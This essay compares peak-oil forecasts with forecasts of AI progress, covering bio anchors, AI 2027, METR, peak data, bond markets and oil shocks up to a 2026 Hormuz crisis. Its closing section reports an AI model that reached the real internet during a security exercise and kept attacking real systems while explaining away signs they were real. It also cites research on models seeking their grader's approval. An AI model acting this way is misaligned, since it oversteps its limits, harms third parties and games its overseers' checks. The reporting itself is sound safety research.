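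Whether oil has peaked also depends on which kinds are counted. Conventional crude peaked between 2005 and 2008, but output of all liquid fuels set a record in 2025. The wider count is the better guide to whether society will run short, because drivers cannot tell which kind of oil went into their petrol. For cost, the narrower count is more useful, since the replacements were more expensive to produce. Campbell and Laherrère had predicted the end of cheap oil, not of oil itself, and they were partly right about price. Oil cost about $13 a barrel in 1998, or about $25 in 2025 money, and averaged $69 in 2025. But 1998 was an unusually cheap year, and a price of $69 has not ruined any country's economy.

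Most of the peak-oil argument's intermediate predictions came true. Explorers found less oil, Britain, Norway and Mexico passed their peaks within about five years of one another, and conventional crude production stopped growing at about the time the pessimists had said. But the optimists expected nearly all of this too, so it does little to show which side was right. Adelman and Deming accepted that old fields run down but expected something to replace them.

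An observation favours one theory over another only if it is more likely under one than the other. If a pessimist and an optimist both thought it 90% likely that North Sea output would fall, the fall gave no reason to prefer either view. The two sides disagreed about whether high prices would bring out enough new oil, and that question stayed open until after 2010. Until then, each new regional peak made the pessimists more confident, though it supported only the least disputed part of their argument. They cited the United States most, and the second rise in its output is the clearest evidence that even a confirmed regional peak may last only until extraction methods change.

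### The bet on the price in 2010

Matthew Simmons, a Houston investment banker and one of the pessimists, argued in his 2005 book *Twilight in the Desert* that Saudi Arabia's oil output was close to its limit. That August, when oil cost about $65 a barrel, he bet $5,000 with an optimist, the *New York Times* columnist John Tierney, that the average price in 2010 would be at least $200 in 2005 dollars. Rita Simon took a share of Tierney's side because her late husband, the economist Julian Simon, had won a similar bet on the price of metals.

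By July 2008 the price of oil had more than doubled, to $147, and Simmons's position looked strong. Then the financial crisis cut demand. The price averaged about $80 in 2010, or $71 in 2005 dollars. Simmons died in August 2010, and his colleagues accepted that he had lost the bet.

He was right that oil would cost more than it did in 2005, but his forecast was too high by a factor of nearly three. The bet was a good test of his belief that a shortage was close enough to triple the price within five years, but a poor test of whether oil had peaked, because a recession or a war could have decided the outcome either way. He deserves credit for stating his belief in a form that could be proved wrong, which few other forecasters did.

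### From peak supply to peak demand

Most forecasters now expect oil output to peak because demand will fall. Such a peak would tend to lower the price, since producers would compete to sell oil before it lost more value, whereas the peak oil movement expected the price to soar.

Forecast dates for the demand peak have also moved. In 2023 the IEA predicted for the first time that demand would peak this decade, at up to 102 million barrels a day, and then decline to 97 million by mid-century, according to The Edge Singapore. All three scenarios in its 2024 outlook had demand peaking before 2030. In 2025 the agency revived its Current Policies Scenario, which assumes governments adopt no measures beyond those already in force. In that scenario demand grows to 105 million barrels a day in 2035 and 113 million in 2050, according to Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025).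 OPEC expects 123 million by mid-century, according to the same article.

Bloomberg's *IEA Now Says Oil Consumption Could Keep Growing to 2050* (2025) attributes the higher figures to slower adoption of electric vehicles. Evans reported that the agency brought the scenario back after pressure from the Trump administration. According to Gas Outlook, the Stated Policies Scenario, which also counts firm plans that are not yet law, still had demand peaking at 102 million barrels a day in 2030, but then falling more slowly than in the previous year's forecast. These totals leave out biofuels, so they are lower than the figures for world supply.

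The IEA published its *World Energy Outlook 2026* in November, during the Hormuz crisis. Evans found that the main scenarios had changed little despite the crisis. The Jerusalem Post's *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026) reports that demand in the Stated Policies Scenario is just over 101 million barrels a day in 2035. The agency also modelled a new Additional Response Case, in which importing countries respond to the crisis by electrifying faster and using energy more efficiently. In that case, demand falls to 97 million barrels a day in 2035 and 85 million in 2050, and electric vehicles displace more than 11 million barrels a day by 2035.

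The IEA does not present any of these as a forecast. Its new case and OPEC's expectation for 2050 differ by 38 million barrels a day, nearly three times current US crude output. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about what governments will do and what kind of car people will buy, and little of it from geology. Those choices are harder to extrapolate than the output of an oil field.

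The world would still need new oil projects after demand peaked. In the Additional Response Case, demand falls by less than 1% a year between 2035 and 2050, while output from existing fields would fall by about 8% a year without investment. In November 2025 S&P Global reported the IEA's estimate that new projects would have to yield 25 million barrels a day over the next decade to keep the market in balance. A year earlier the agency had said the risk of underinvestment had receded, because it expected demand to peak by 2030. If companies invest less because they expect an early peak in demand, and the peak comes late, they could cause the kind of shortage that the pessimists expected from geology.

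## AI forecasts checked against events

Forecasters have been predicting when powerful AI will arrive for decades, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to ask whether the argument's intermediate predictions have come true. Some early forecasts were badly wrong. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would match people in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. He had estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and calculated when computers would match that number. The best-known forecast of the early 2020s refined his method.

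### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith also worked, forecast when we would have "transformative AI", meaning AI that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold. Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors*, gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

She compared the computation needed to train such a system with the computation developers could obtain. If the available amount grows by a constant factor each year, then

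years to wait = log(required ÷ available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Nobody knew how much computation was required, so Cotra took several guesses from biology, which she called anchors. One was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and another was the computation all animals' nervous systems performed over evolution. According to Epoch AI, she spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

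Available compute grew because companies bought more and cheaper chips, and because better algorithms got more out of each operation. Forecasters combine the two as effective compute, the number of operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with later measurements. She had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

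Most of the error was in algorithmic efficiency, which roughly tripled each year, while Cotra had assumed it would grow about 30% a year. Alexander estimates the total gap AI had to cross at about 12 orders of magnitude. The table shows how long a forecaster in 2020 would have expected that to take, depending on which terms they got right.

| Terms the forecaster gets right | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold | Date |
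|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Hardware only | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| Algorithms only | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| Both | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she expected spending to grow more slowly after a few years. She based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She then lowered the rate because she thought researchers improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score than on general ability. Later research showed that progress is much faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet found the easy improvements. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of her model than on any other. A reader who posted a review under *Draft report on AI timelines*,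 her announcement of the work, worried that the required computation would fall faster than she projected.

Required computation has the same role in this argument as URR has in Hubbert's. Critics attacked the strange anchors used to estimate it, much as Hubbert's critics attacked his URR, but an error in either number moves the date only a little. At 10.7-fold annual growth, needing ten times as much computation adds about one year. The growth rate mattered most, and Cotra underestimated the part of it that depends on ingenuity, so she expected powerful AI too late. The peak oil forecasters also underestimated ingenuity, which led them to expect a shortage too soon.

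*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* objects that estimating the required computation is the hard part of the problem. The objection is fair because a measured growth rate shows how fast computation is increasing but not how much is needed. It matters less while growth is so fast, because a thousandfold error in the estimate shifts the forecast by only three years. If growth slowed to the rate Cotra assumed, the same error would shift it by more than five.

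The growth rate also depends on what people count, as oil output does. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of efficiency gains, all roughly 3- or 4-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, where Soares works, gets 16- to 60-fold. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once some model has reached it, and it includes the later stages of training.

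The evidence so far refutes Cotra's inputs but not her date of 2052, which is still 26 years away. Alexander calls a median in the 2050s implausible partly because most people in the debate now expect human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He also cites a recalculation of Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which gives 2030 when it uses the measured growth rates. Both points compare Cotra's forecast with other forecasts, not with the event she forecast, a tenfold speedup in world economic growth. That speedup has not happened, and her forecast will fail only if it happens long before 2052 or long after.

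### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group supported the story with a forecast of when AI could do the work of an AI company's programmers. One of the forecast's two methods extrapolated AI models' time horizons. METR, which evaluates AI models, times skilled people on various software tasks, and a model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. In early 2025 the longest 80% time horizon was 15 minutes.

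In the accelerating version of the forecast, the first doubling of the horizon took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The doublings become so short that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029, whatever its starting value. The pseudonymous physicist titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025) that this would be true even if AI had started with a horizon of a nanosecond.

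titotal's stronger objection was that METR had only 11 data points. Two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted those points almost equally well, yet one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each defensible to someone willing to discount certain points. They put the arrival of superhuman programmers anywhere between mid-2026 and 2035, or never. A bell curve fitted to early oil output has the same weakness.

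AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded a few mistakes and rejected most of the criticism. By then Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, had revised the model and moved his median from about 2028 to 2030.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026. Starting from 15 minutes in February 2025, METR's long-run trend of one doubling every seven months would have given one hour by then. The accelerating curve and a steady doubling every four months both give about three hours. For December 2026, the four-month doubling gives 11 hours and the accelerating curve about 20. Todd had forecast about six, and in October he thought this was on track. If he is right, the horizon has grown faster than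 METR's long-run trend but will fall short of both faster curves.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their group's own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule. The scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, by Todd's count, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

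The group's dates have moved in both directions. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, moved his median date for an AI so good at programming that a company would sooner lose all its human programmers than stop using it from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon such a system would need, and they turned instead to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. Revisions in both directions suggest that the group's forecasts are imprecise, whereas Campbell's revisions suggest bias, because he moved his peak later each time the date passed.

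METR's study of Anthropic prompted the largest change in the forecasts, on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had before October 2025, and guessed that AI itself now caused about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.7 times the old one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group's model had given a speedup that large from AI under a 4% chance less than three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. All of the forecasters now think that an AI better than the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

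When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. The group mostly blamed its model, but METR's estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report. A true figure of 1.1 would mean that little has changed. The public version omits the evidence for METR's view that growth in training compute cannot explain the change.

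Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. As with Hubbert's estimates of the URR, the agreement supports the result less than it seems to, because several of the methods use recent figures from Anthropic. Whether a speed-up of 1.7 would keep producing further speed-ups depends on the returns parameter r, which nobody has measured for this kind of research.

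### Scored forecasts

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's rule is that whatever they promise in six months will take six to 18 months.

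Todd's forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He expected 23% on a programming test by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

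His median forecast for the yearly revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which now looks high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on national output or employment by now.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger and more formal test. In 2022 it asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about threats to humanity. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had since resolved. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the progress AI then made on four benchmarks, and experts had given 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

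The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50–4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Across all the questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

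Peak oil forecasters expected too little supply, and most AI forecasters expected too little progress. Both groups underestimated what people would achieve with money and a strong incentive. In oil, the people who made this mistake were the ones giving warnings, while in AI they were the ones who thought the danger was distant. A critic who cites peak oil as a reason to expect AI to stall is therefore relying on the kind of forecast that failed.

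Accurate forecasts of AI's abilities help show whether highly capable AI is possible and near. They do not test the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, because someone who expects such AI to be safe could have made the same forecasts. A score in a mathematics competition is no evidence about what a system aims at or whether people could correct it. Fast progress matters to the rest of the argument mainly because it leaves less time to find and fix problems.

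The tournament offers some direct evidence that short-term forecasting accuracy is separate from judgement about long-term risk. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts had been less wrong about AI progress, but when the Forecasting Research Institute compared individuals, accuracy on the resolved questions, which covered the first three years, had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The experts' better record on AI progress is therefore little reason to favour their extinction estimate.

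### Peak data

One forecast of an AI slowdown has nearly the same form as Hubbert's argument. Language models learn from text that people have written, the supply of that text is limited, and developers were using it at an exponentially growing rate.

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision they put the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected training runs to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. The date moved later partly because developers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model as well as edited books and articles, and that a model could benefit from seeing the same text several times. The usable stock grew as people learned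 to use poorer material, as Zimmermann had said resources do.

The growth rate again matters more than the size of the stock of text. Training sets were growing about 2.4-fold a year, so ten times as much text would postpone exhaustion by only 2.6 years.

At a conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said the field had reached peak data because there is only one internet. He concluded that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would end in its present form. He named synthetic data and models that reason at length among the possible replacements, and did not conclude that AI would stop improving. Other people took the end of easy data to mean a general slowdown.

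The replacements arrived quickly. One was reasoning training, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training process strengthens the steps that led to correct ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied this to a pre-trained model, without human-written solutions to imitate, and the model's score on a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. Similarly, the two OpenAI models that Kaplan compared, GPT-4o and o1, predict text almost equally well but differ greatly in ability. Epoch AI (2026) concluded that capabilities accelerated in 2025 and attributed much of the acceleration to reasoning models.

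Synthetic data, meaning text that models or other programs generate, had a more mixed record. A 2024 paper in *Nature* showed that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output degrade, as rare facts and phrasings drop out. In later experiments, the damage mostly disappeared when developers kept the human text and added the synthetic text to it. Synthetic data works best where a computer can discard the errors. For example, Google DeepMind trained a geometry program on 100 million machine-generated examples, each with a computer-derived proof.

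That dependence on checking limits reasoning training, because machines can check answers in mathematics and programming but mostly can't check legal strategy or judgement about people. The training also needs a great deal of computing power. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI and Anthropic warned in early 2025 that they could keep scaling it up at the rate they were going for only one or two years before they reached the limits of their computers. After that, it can grow only as fast as the supply of computing power.

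The peak data forecast may still prove right about human text, as the pessimists were roughly right about conventional oil. The 2028 date has not arrived, and outsiders cannot see how much text the AI companies have used. But the forecast of a slowdown failed within a year because it did not account for substitutes for human text.

### Interest rates and bets

Forecasts cost little to make, so economists often prefer evidence from people who lose money when they are wrong. In January 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates show what investors believe about AI. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die soon. Either belief should raise the rate that borrowers must pay. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is

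r = ρ + γg + h

Here r is the interest rate, unrelated to the returns parameter. ρ measures impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, and h is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, g is 2% and h is zero, the interest rate is 3%. Growth of 10% a year would raise it to 11%, and a 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise it from 3% to 8%.

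At the time, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 1.5%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, for decades. By 2025 the rate was about 2.5%, but large government deficits could explain the increase. A 2025 study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term rates tended to fall after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, whereas growing expectations of explosive growth or extinction should raise them.

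The bond market evidence shows what investors believed better than it shows whether they were right. Even the subject experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, and bond traders had no obvious reason to know better. Oil markets have made large errors in the other direction. In the spring of 2008, traders were paying about $140 a barrel for oil to be delivered in late 2016, when the price was about $50. Someone who is sure of extinction also finds it hard to profit from the belief. They could in principle borrow heavily and spend the money now, but few banks will lend an ordinary person much for 30 years for that purpose.

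In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of the world ending by then is 50%. Alexander noted in his earlier review that Yudkowsky was not entirely serious about these odds. The bet is also a loan, so the break-even probability is lower once interest is counted. Doubling the money over 13 years takes interest of 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could earn 2% above inflation on the $100, he would break even at a probability of about 35%. Someone who would gladly borrow at 5.5% above inflation could accept the bet without expecting any catastrophe.

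Other bets concern the economy. A critic quoted in the comments on Astral Codex Ten offered to bet Alexander $5,000, on terms the critic had written, that AI will not meaningfully disrupt the economy by February 2029. That bet would test the forecasts of rapid change. Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky is one of the few that tests the claim of catastrophe, but its result could only be recorded if Yudkowsky lost, because his winning would mean that everyone had died.

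## Oil shocks as tests of the collapse claim

Nobody can run an AI catastrophe as an experiment, but the world has suddenly lost large amounts of oil several times. Those losses can be used to test the collapse claim, regardless of any errors in the forecasters' dates. If industrial society would collapse because it cannot run on less oil, it should at least begin to collapse when a war or an embargo cuts the supply.

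### How bad the pessimists expected a shortage to be

Robert Hirsch, Roger Bezdek and Robert Wendling wrote the most careful version of the argument in a 2005 study for the US Department of Energy. They asked how quickly a crash programme could make up for missing oil with more efficient vehicles, fuel from coal and natural gas, oil sands, and better recovery from old fields. They assumed that demand would otherwise have grown by 2% a year and that output would fall by 2% a year after the peak. Ten years after the peak, demand would be 22% above the peak level and output 18% below it, a gap equal to 40% of peak output.

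If governments started the programme at the peak, fuel would be short for more than twenty years. Starting ten years earlier would help a lot but still leave a shortage about a decade after the peak. Starting twenty years earlier might avoid one altogether. More than half of the 40% gap after ten years comes from growth in demand. In the two decades after 2005, demand grew about half as fast as Hirsch assumed. With growth of 1% a year, the gap would be 29%.

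Hirsch expected unprecedented economic, social and political damage, but he did not predict collapse. In a 2008 paper he settled on a rule of thumb that each 1% shortfall in oil supply would lower world output by roughly 1%. By that rule, a 40% shortfall would cause a deeper slump than the Great Depression, when American output fell by more than a quarter.

The American engineer Richard Duncan predicted the collapse of industrial civilisation, which he thought would last about a century, from 1930 to 2030. He named this the Olduvai theory, after the gorge in Tanzania where archaeologists found some of the oldest known stone tools. Duncan measured civilisation's rise and fall by world energy use per person, which he believed had peaked in 1979. He expected permanent blackouts to spread from about 2012 and world population to fall to 2 billion by 2050.

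World energy use per person passed its 1979 level in the 2000s, the blackouts Duncan predicted did not happen, and world population is now above 8 billion. Energy use per person was also a poor measure of collapse. Britain uses over a third less energy per person than it did in 2000, partly because some of its factories moved abroad, and it is still an industrial society.

### Four earlier shocks

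| Shock | Largest loss of oil | Duration | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab embargo, 1973–74 | about 7% of world output | five months | world growth fell from about 6% in 1973 to under 1% in 1975 |
| Iranian revolution, 1978–79 | about 9% of world output, or 4% after increases elsewhere | six months | world growth fell from about 4% in 1979 to under 2% in 1980 |
| Price rise, 2004–08 | none, but output stalled | four years | world growth stayed near 4% until 2007 |
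| Cuba after Soviet deliveries | more than half of its oil imports | about a decade | Cuban output fell by about a third |
| Hormuz crisis, 2026 | about 12% of world output | nine months so far | world growth of 3.5% in 2025, with 3.1% forecast for 2026 |

In October 1973 Arab producers cut oil production and stopped sales to the United States and other countries that had supported Israel in that month's war. Exporters raised the official price from about $3 a barrel to almost $12. American drivers queued for hours, partly because price controls kept petrol prices too low for supply to meet demand. The United States lowered its speed limit to 55 miles an hour, and several European governments banned driving on Sundays. American GDP fell by about 3%, and many rich countries had their worst recession since the 1930s, but the world economy did not shrink.

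During the Iranian revolution, other producers replaced more than half of the lost oil, yet the price more than doubled as companies rushed to fill their tanks. Central banks then raised interest rates steeply to bring inflation down. Economists still disagree about how much the oil shock and the higher interest rates each contributed to the recession that followed. Ben Bernanke and two colleagues argued in 1997 that the Federal Reserve's response had caused much of the economic damage, and James Hamilton, a longtime scholar of oil shocks, disputed their estimate.

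The lasting adaptation was a shift to more efficient cars and other fuels, which came after the queues at petrol stations had ended. France, for example, built enough reactors to get about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power.

Between 2004 and 2008, demand for oil grew quickly, above all in China, while output stayed nearly flat. No one cut off supplies, so those years resemble the early stage of a peak more closely than an embargo does. The world economy grew strongly for most of that time, even though the price of oil had more than quadrupled by July 2008. Americans drove less and bought smaller cars. Hamilton estimated in 2009 that without the price rise the United States would have avoided recession until the financial crisis of autumn 2008.

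Cuba's oil shock came closest to what the pessimists feared. The Soviet Union had sold it about 13 million tonnes of oil a year on easy terms, and when the Soviet system broke up, the island's oil imports fell by more than half. Tractors stood idle and the power was out for much of the day. Average food intake fell from about 2,900 calories a day in 1988 to about 1,900 in 1993. Adults lost around 5 kilograms each, and more than 50,000 people suffered nerve damage, which doctors linked to poor nutrition.

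Cuba's government imported over a million Chinese bicycles, farmers went back to oxen, and people in Havana grew vegetables on vacant land. Peak oil activists admired this, and a 2006 documentary presented Cuba as a model for the rest of the world. But Cuba had lost most of its foreign trade and its Soviet subsidies along with the oil, so the loss of oil explains only part of the hunger. The state survived, and output did not recover until well into the 2000s.

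North Korea lost its Soviet oil at the same time as Cuba and had a famine that killed at least several hundred thousand people. In 2010 the political scientist Jörg Friedrichs compared the two countries to study how societies might respond to peak oil. He also included Japan, which went to war in 1941 after the United States cut off most of its oil. Floods and farm policy contributed to the North Korean famine too, but the comparison shows that similar losses of oil can do very different amounts of harm depending on what the government does. The Japanese case also gives pessimists a stronger argument than fuel shortages alone, since a state that is short of oil may try to take another country's.

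### The Hormuz crisis of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the exit from the Persian Gulf. About a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas normally passes through it. In April world supply was 95.1 million barrels a day, 12.8 million less than in February, according to IEA figures in Frontier Africa Reports' *Global Oil Demand to Fall 420,000 Barrels in 2026, says IEA*. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035* reported that the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels by November. That is nearly four weeks of world consumption.

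Oil prices rose and fell with the fighting. Strategic Energy Map's *Energy infrastructure news* (2026), a log of attacks and closures, puts Brent crude at about $72 before the war. A ceasefire in April and an agreement in June brought the price back to roughly that level, but the truce broke down in July. The United States then blockaded Iranian ports, Yemen's Houthis attacked Saudi shipping in the Red Sea, and in September drones shut the Saudi pipeline that bypasses the strait.

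North Sea Dated, the price of actual cargoes, reached $136 a barrel on 8 October and fell to about $93 by mid-November, according to Financial News' *IEA says oil supply overtakes demand as North Sea Dated falls 32%* (2026). Adjusted for inflation, $136 is well below the 2008 peak of $147. Diesel was a worse problem than crude, because the Gulf also exports refined fuels and those shipments were still at about half their pre-war level. European diesel cost nearly $180 a barrel in November.

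In March, IEA members pledged to release a record 400 million barrels from emergency reserves. Reuters reported that 71 million of these were still to come by the end of February 2027. Including commercial stocks, the world had drawn down 462 million barrels by the end of October, about a sixth of what the Gulf had lost. The United States, Canada, Brazil, Argentina and Guyana also pumped a combined 1.6 million more barrels a day.

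Lower consumption made the biggest difference. The world used 5 million barrels a day less in the second quarter than a year earlier, and 3.8 million less in the third. China's crude imports fell by 4.6 million barrels a day, or 40%, between February and May, which left more for other buyers (Modern Power Systems). Newswav reported in March that the IEA had urged people to work from home and governments to lower motorway speed limits.

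Some of the saving came from rationing, by price or by official order. In the Philippines, which buys most of its oil from the Middle East, diesel rose above 140 pesos a litre, or more than $10 a US gallon. In November Egypt cut the gas supply of some fertiliser factories by a third because it could not afford the imports.

The harm may reach people who burn very little oil. The Gulf supplies 35% of the world's ammonia fertiliser, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University, so the crisis threatens harvests far from the Strait of Hormuz. Xinhua's *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (2026) reports that more than 4 billion people live in countries that got over 30% of their oil through the strait. Exporters suffered too. Iraq put its losses at $60 billion.

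The world economy has slowed much less than Hirsch's rule implies. The IEA expects consumption in 2026 to be about 3% below its pre-war forecast, so under the rule world output would be about 3% lower. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts growth of 3.1% this year, slightly more than it expected in July and only 0.4 points less than in 2025. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) attributes some of this resilience to heavy spending on AI, so the oil shock must have reduced growth by more than 0.4 points. But for the rule to hold, AI spending would have to have added over two points to world growth.

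Outcomes also vary widely around the average, and the IMF warned that low-income countries remained vulnerable (Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026)). The effect is small partly because the world now uses less than half as much oil per dollar of output as it did in 1973, so the same percentage loss does less damage.

This shock also arrived when buyers had alternatives. Electric vehicles already made up about a quarter of new car sales. Phenomenal World (2026) quotes analysts at the research group Ember who call this the first energy shock "with a superior alternative". Fatih Birol, who now heads the IEA, told Evans that the crisis was "turbocharging" the switch to electricity. Since February, 25 countries have announced new policies to encourage the switch, and imports of solar panels and batteries have risen quickly in Africa and Asia.

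The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects that electricity's share of final energy use will rise from about 23% to nearly 30% by 2035. If shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stays dangerous, the oil the world needs to send through it could fall from 20 million barrels a day before the war to under 2 million by 2035, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026). Gulf producers are planning new pipelines that bypass the strait.

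There are reasons to discount some of this. The IEA warned that inadequate grids and too few charging points could slow the change. Countries at the UN climate talks in Turkey in November failed to adopt a goal of 35% electricity by 2035. Fossil fuel demand falls only a little in four of the outlook's five scenarios (Beer, 2026, *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*).

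### Why a permanent decline might be different

Large losses of oil supply have repeatedly caused recession and hardship, and hunger in poor or isolated countries, but not the breakdown of industrial society. The pessimists can fairly object that all the worldwide losses were temporary. Hirsch wrote that "past 'energy crisis' experience will provide relatively little guidance" because the decline after a peak would not be temporary. A decline of 4% a year would take about three years to remove as much oil as the world lost between February and April 2026, and by the tenth year it would have removed a third of the supply. Reserves would be little help, since the 462 million barrels drawn from them this year would cover such a decline for about nine months.

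A slow decline would also give people more time to replace their equipment than a sudden loss does. If cars last about 15 years and a quarter of new ones are electric, roughly 1.7% of the cars on the road switch away from oil each year. That would nearly keep up with a decline of 2% a year, while a decline of 4% would require 60% of new cars to be electric. But cars use only about a quarter of the world's oil, and lorries, ships, aircraft and chemical plants are harder to convert.

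The best evidence about a gradual fall in oil output comes from the years after 1979, when it dropped by between 3% and 4% a year worldwide for four years. Growth was weak and a debt crisis hit Latin America, but the world economy still expanded by about 7% in total. Customers chose to use less oil in response to its price, and owners of power stations had cheap replacements. Oil now generates less than 3% of the world's electricity, so power stations have little left to save, but the alternative to oil for cars is much better than it was in 1980.

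Campbell also argued for collapse on the basis of debt instead of fuel. Banks lend on the expectation that the economy will grow, he argued, so if a falling oil supply ended growth for good, borrowers could not repay and the financial system would fail. No temporary shock can test this, because lenders expect growth to return. Japan has carried very large debts through three decades of slow growth, which shows that a financial system can survive near-stagnation, but not whether it could survive if output shrank every year and everyone expected that to continue.

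## What experiments and incidents with AI systems show

The oil shocks partly tested whether losing oil brings down industrial society. Experiments and accidents with AI partly test whether harm follows from capability, but capability alone does not decide the outcome. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed two of its models, roughly equal in ability, that had reached the real internet by mistake during security exercises. One kept attacking real systems while explaining away the signs that they were real, and the other stopped when it realised its mistake. Because similarly capable models behaved differently, the useful evidence is about whether training produces unintended aims and what systems do with those aims outside the laboratory.

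### Models that side with their grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model is trying to do good work or to win its grader's approval, which they call reward-seeking. The two aims usually look alike.

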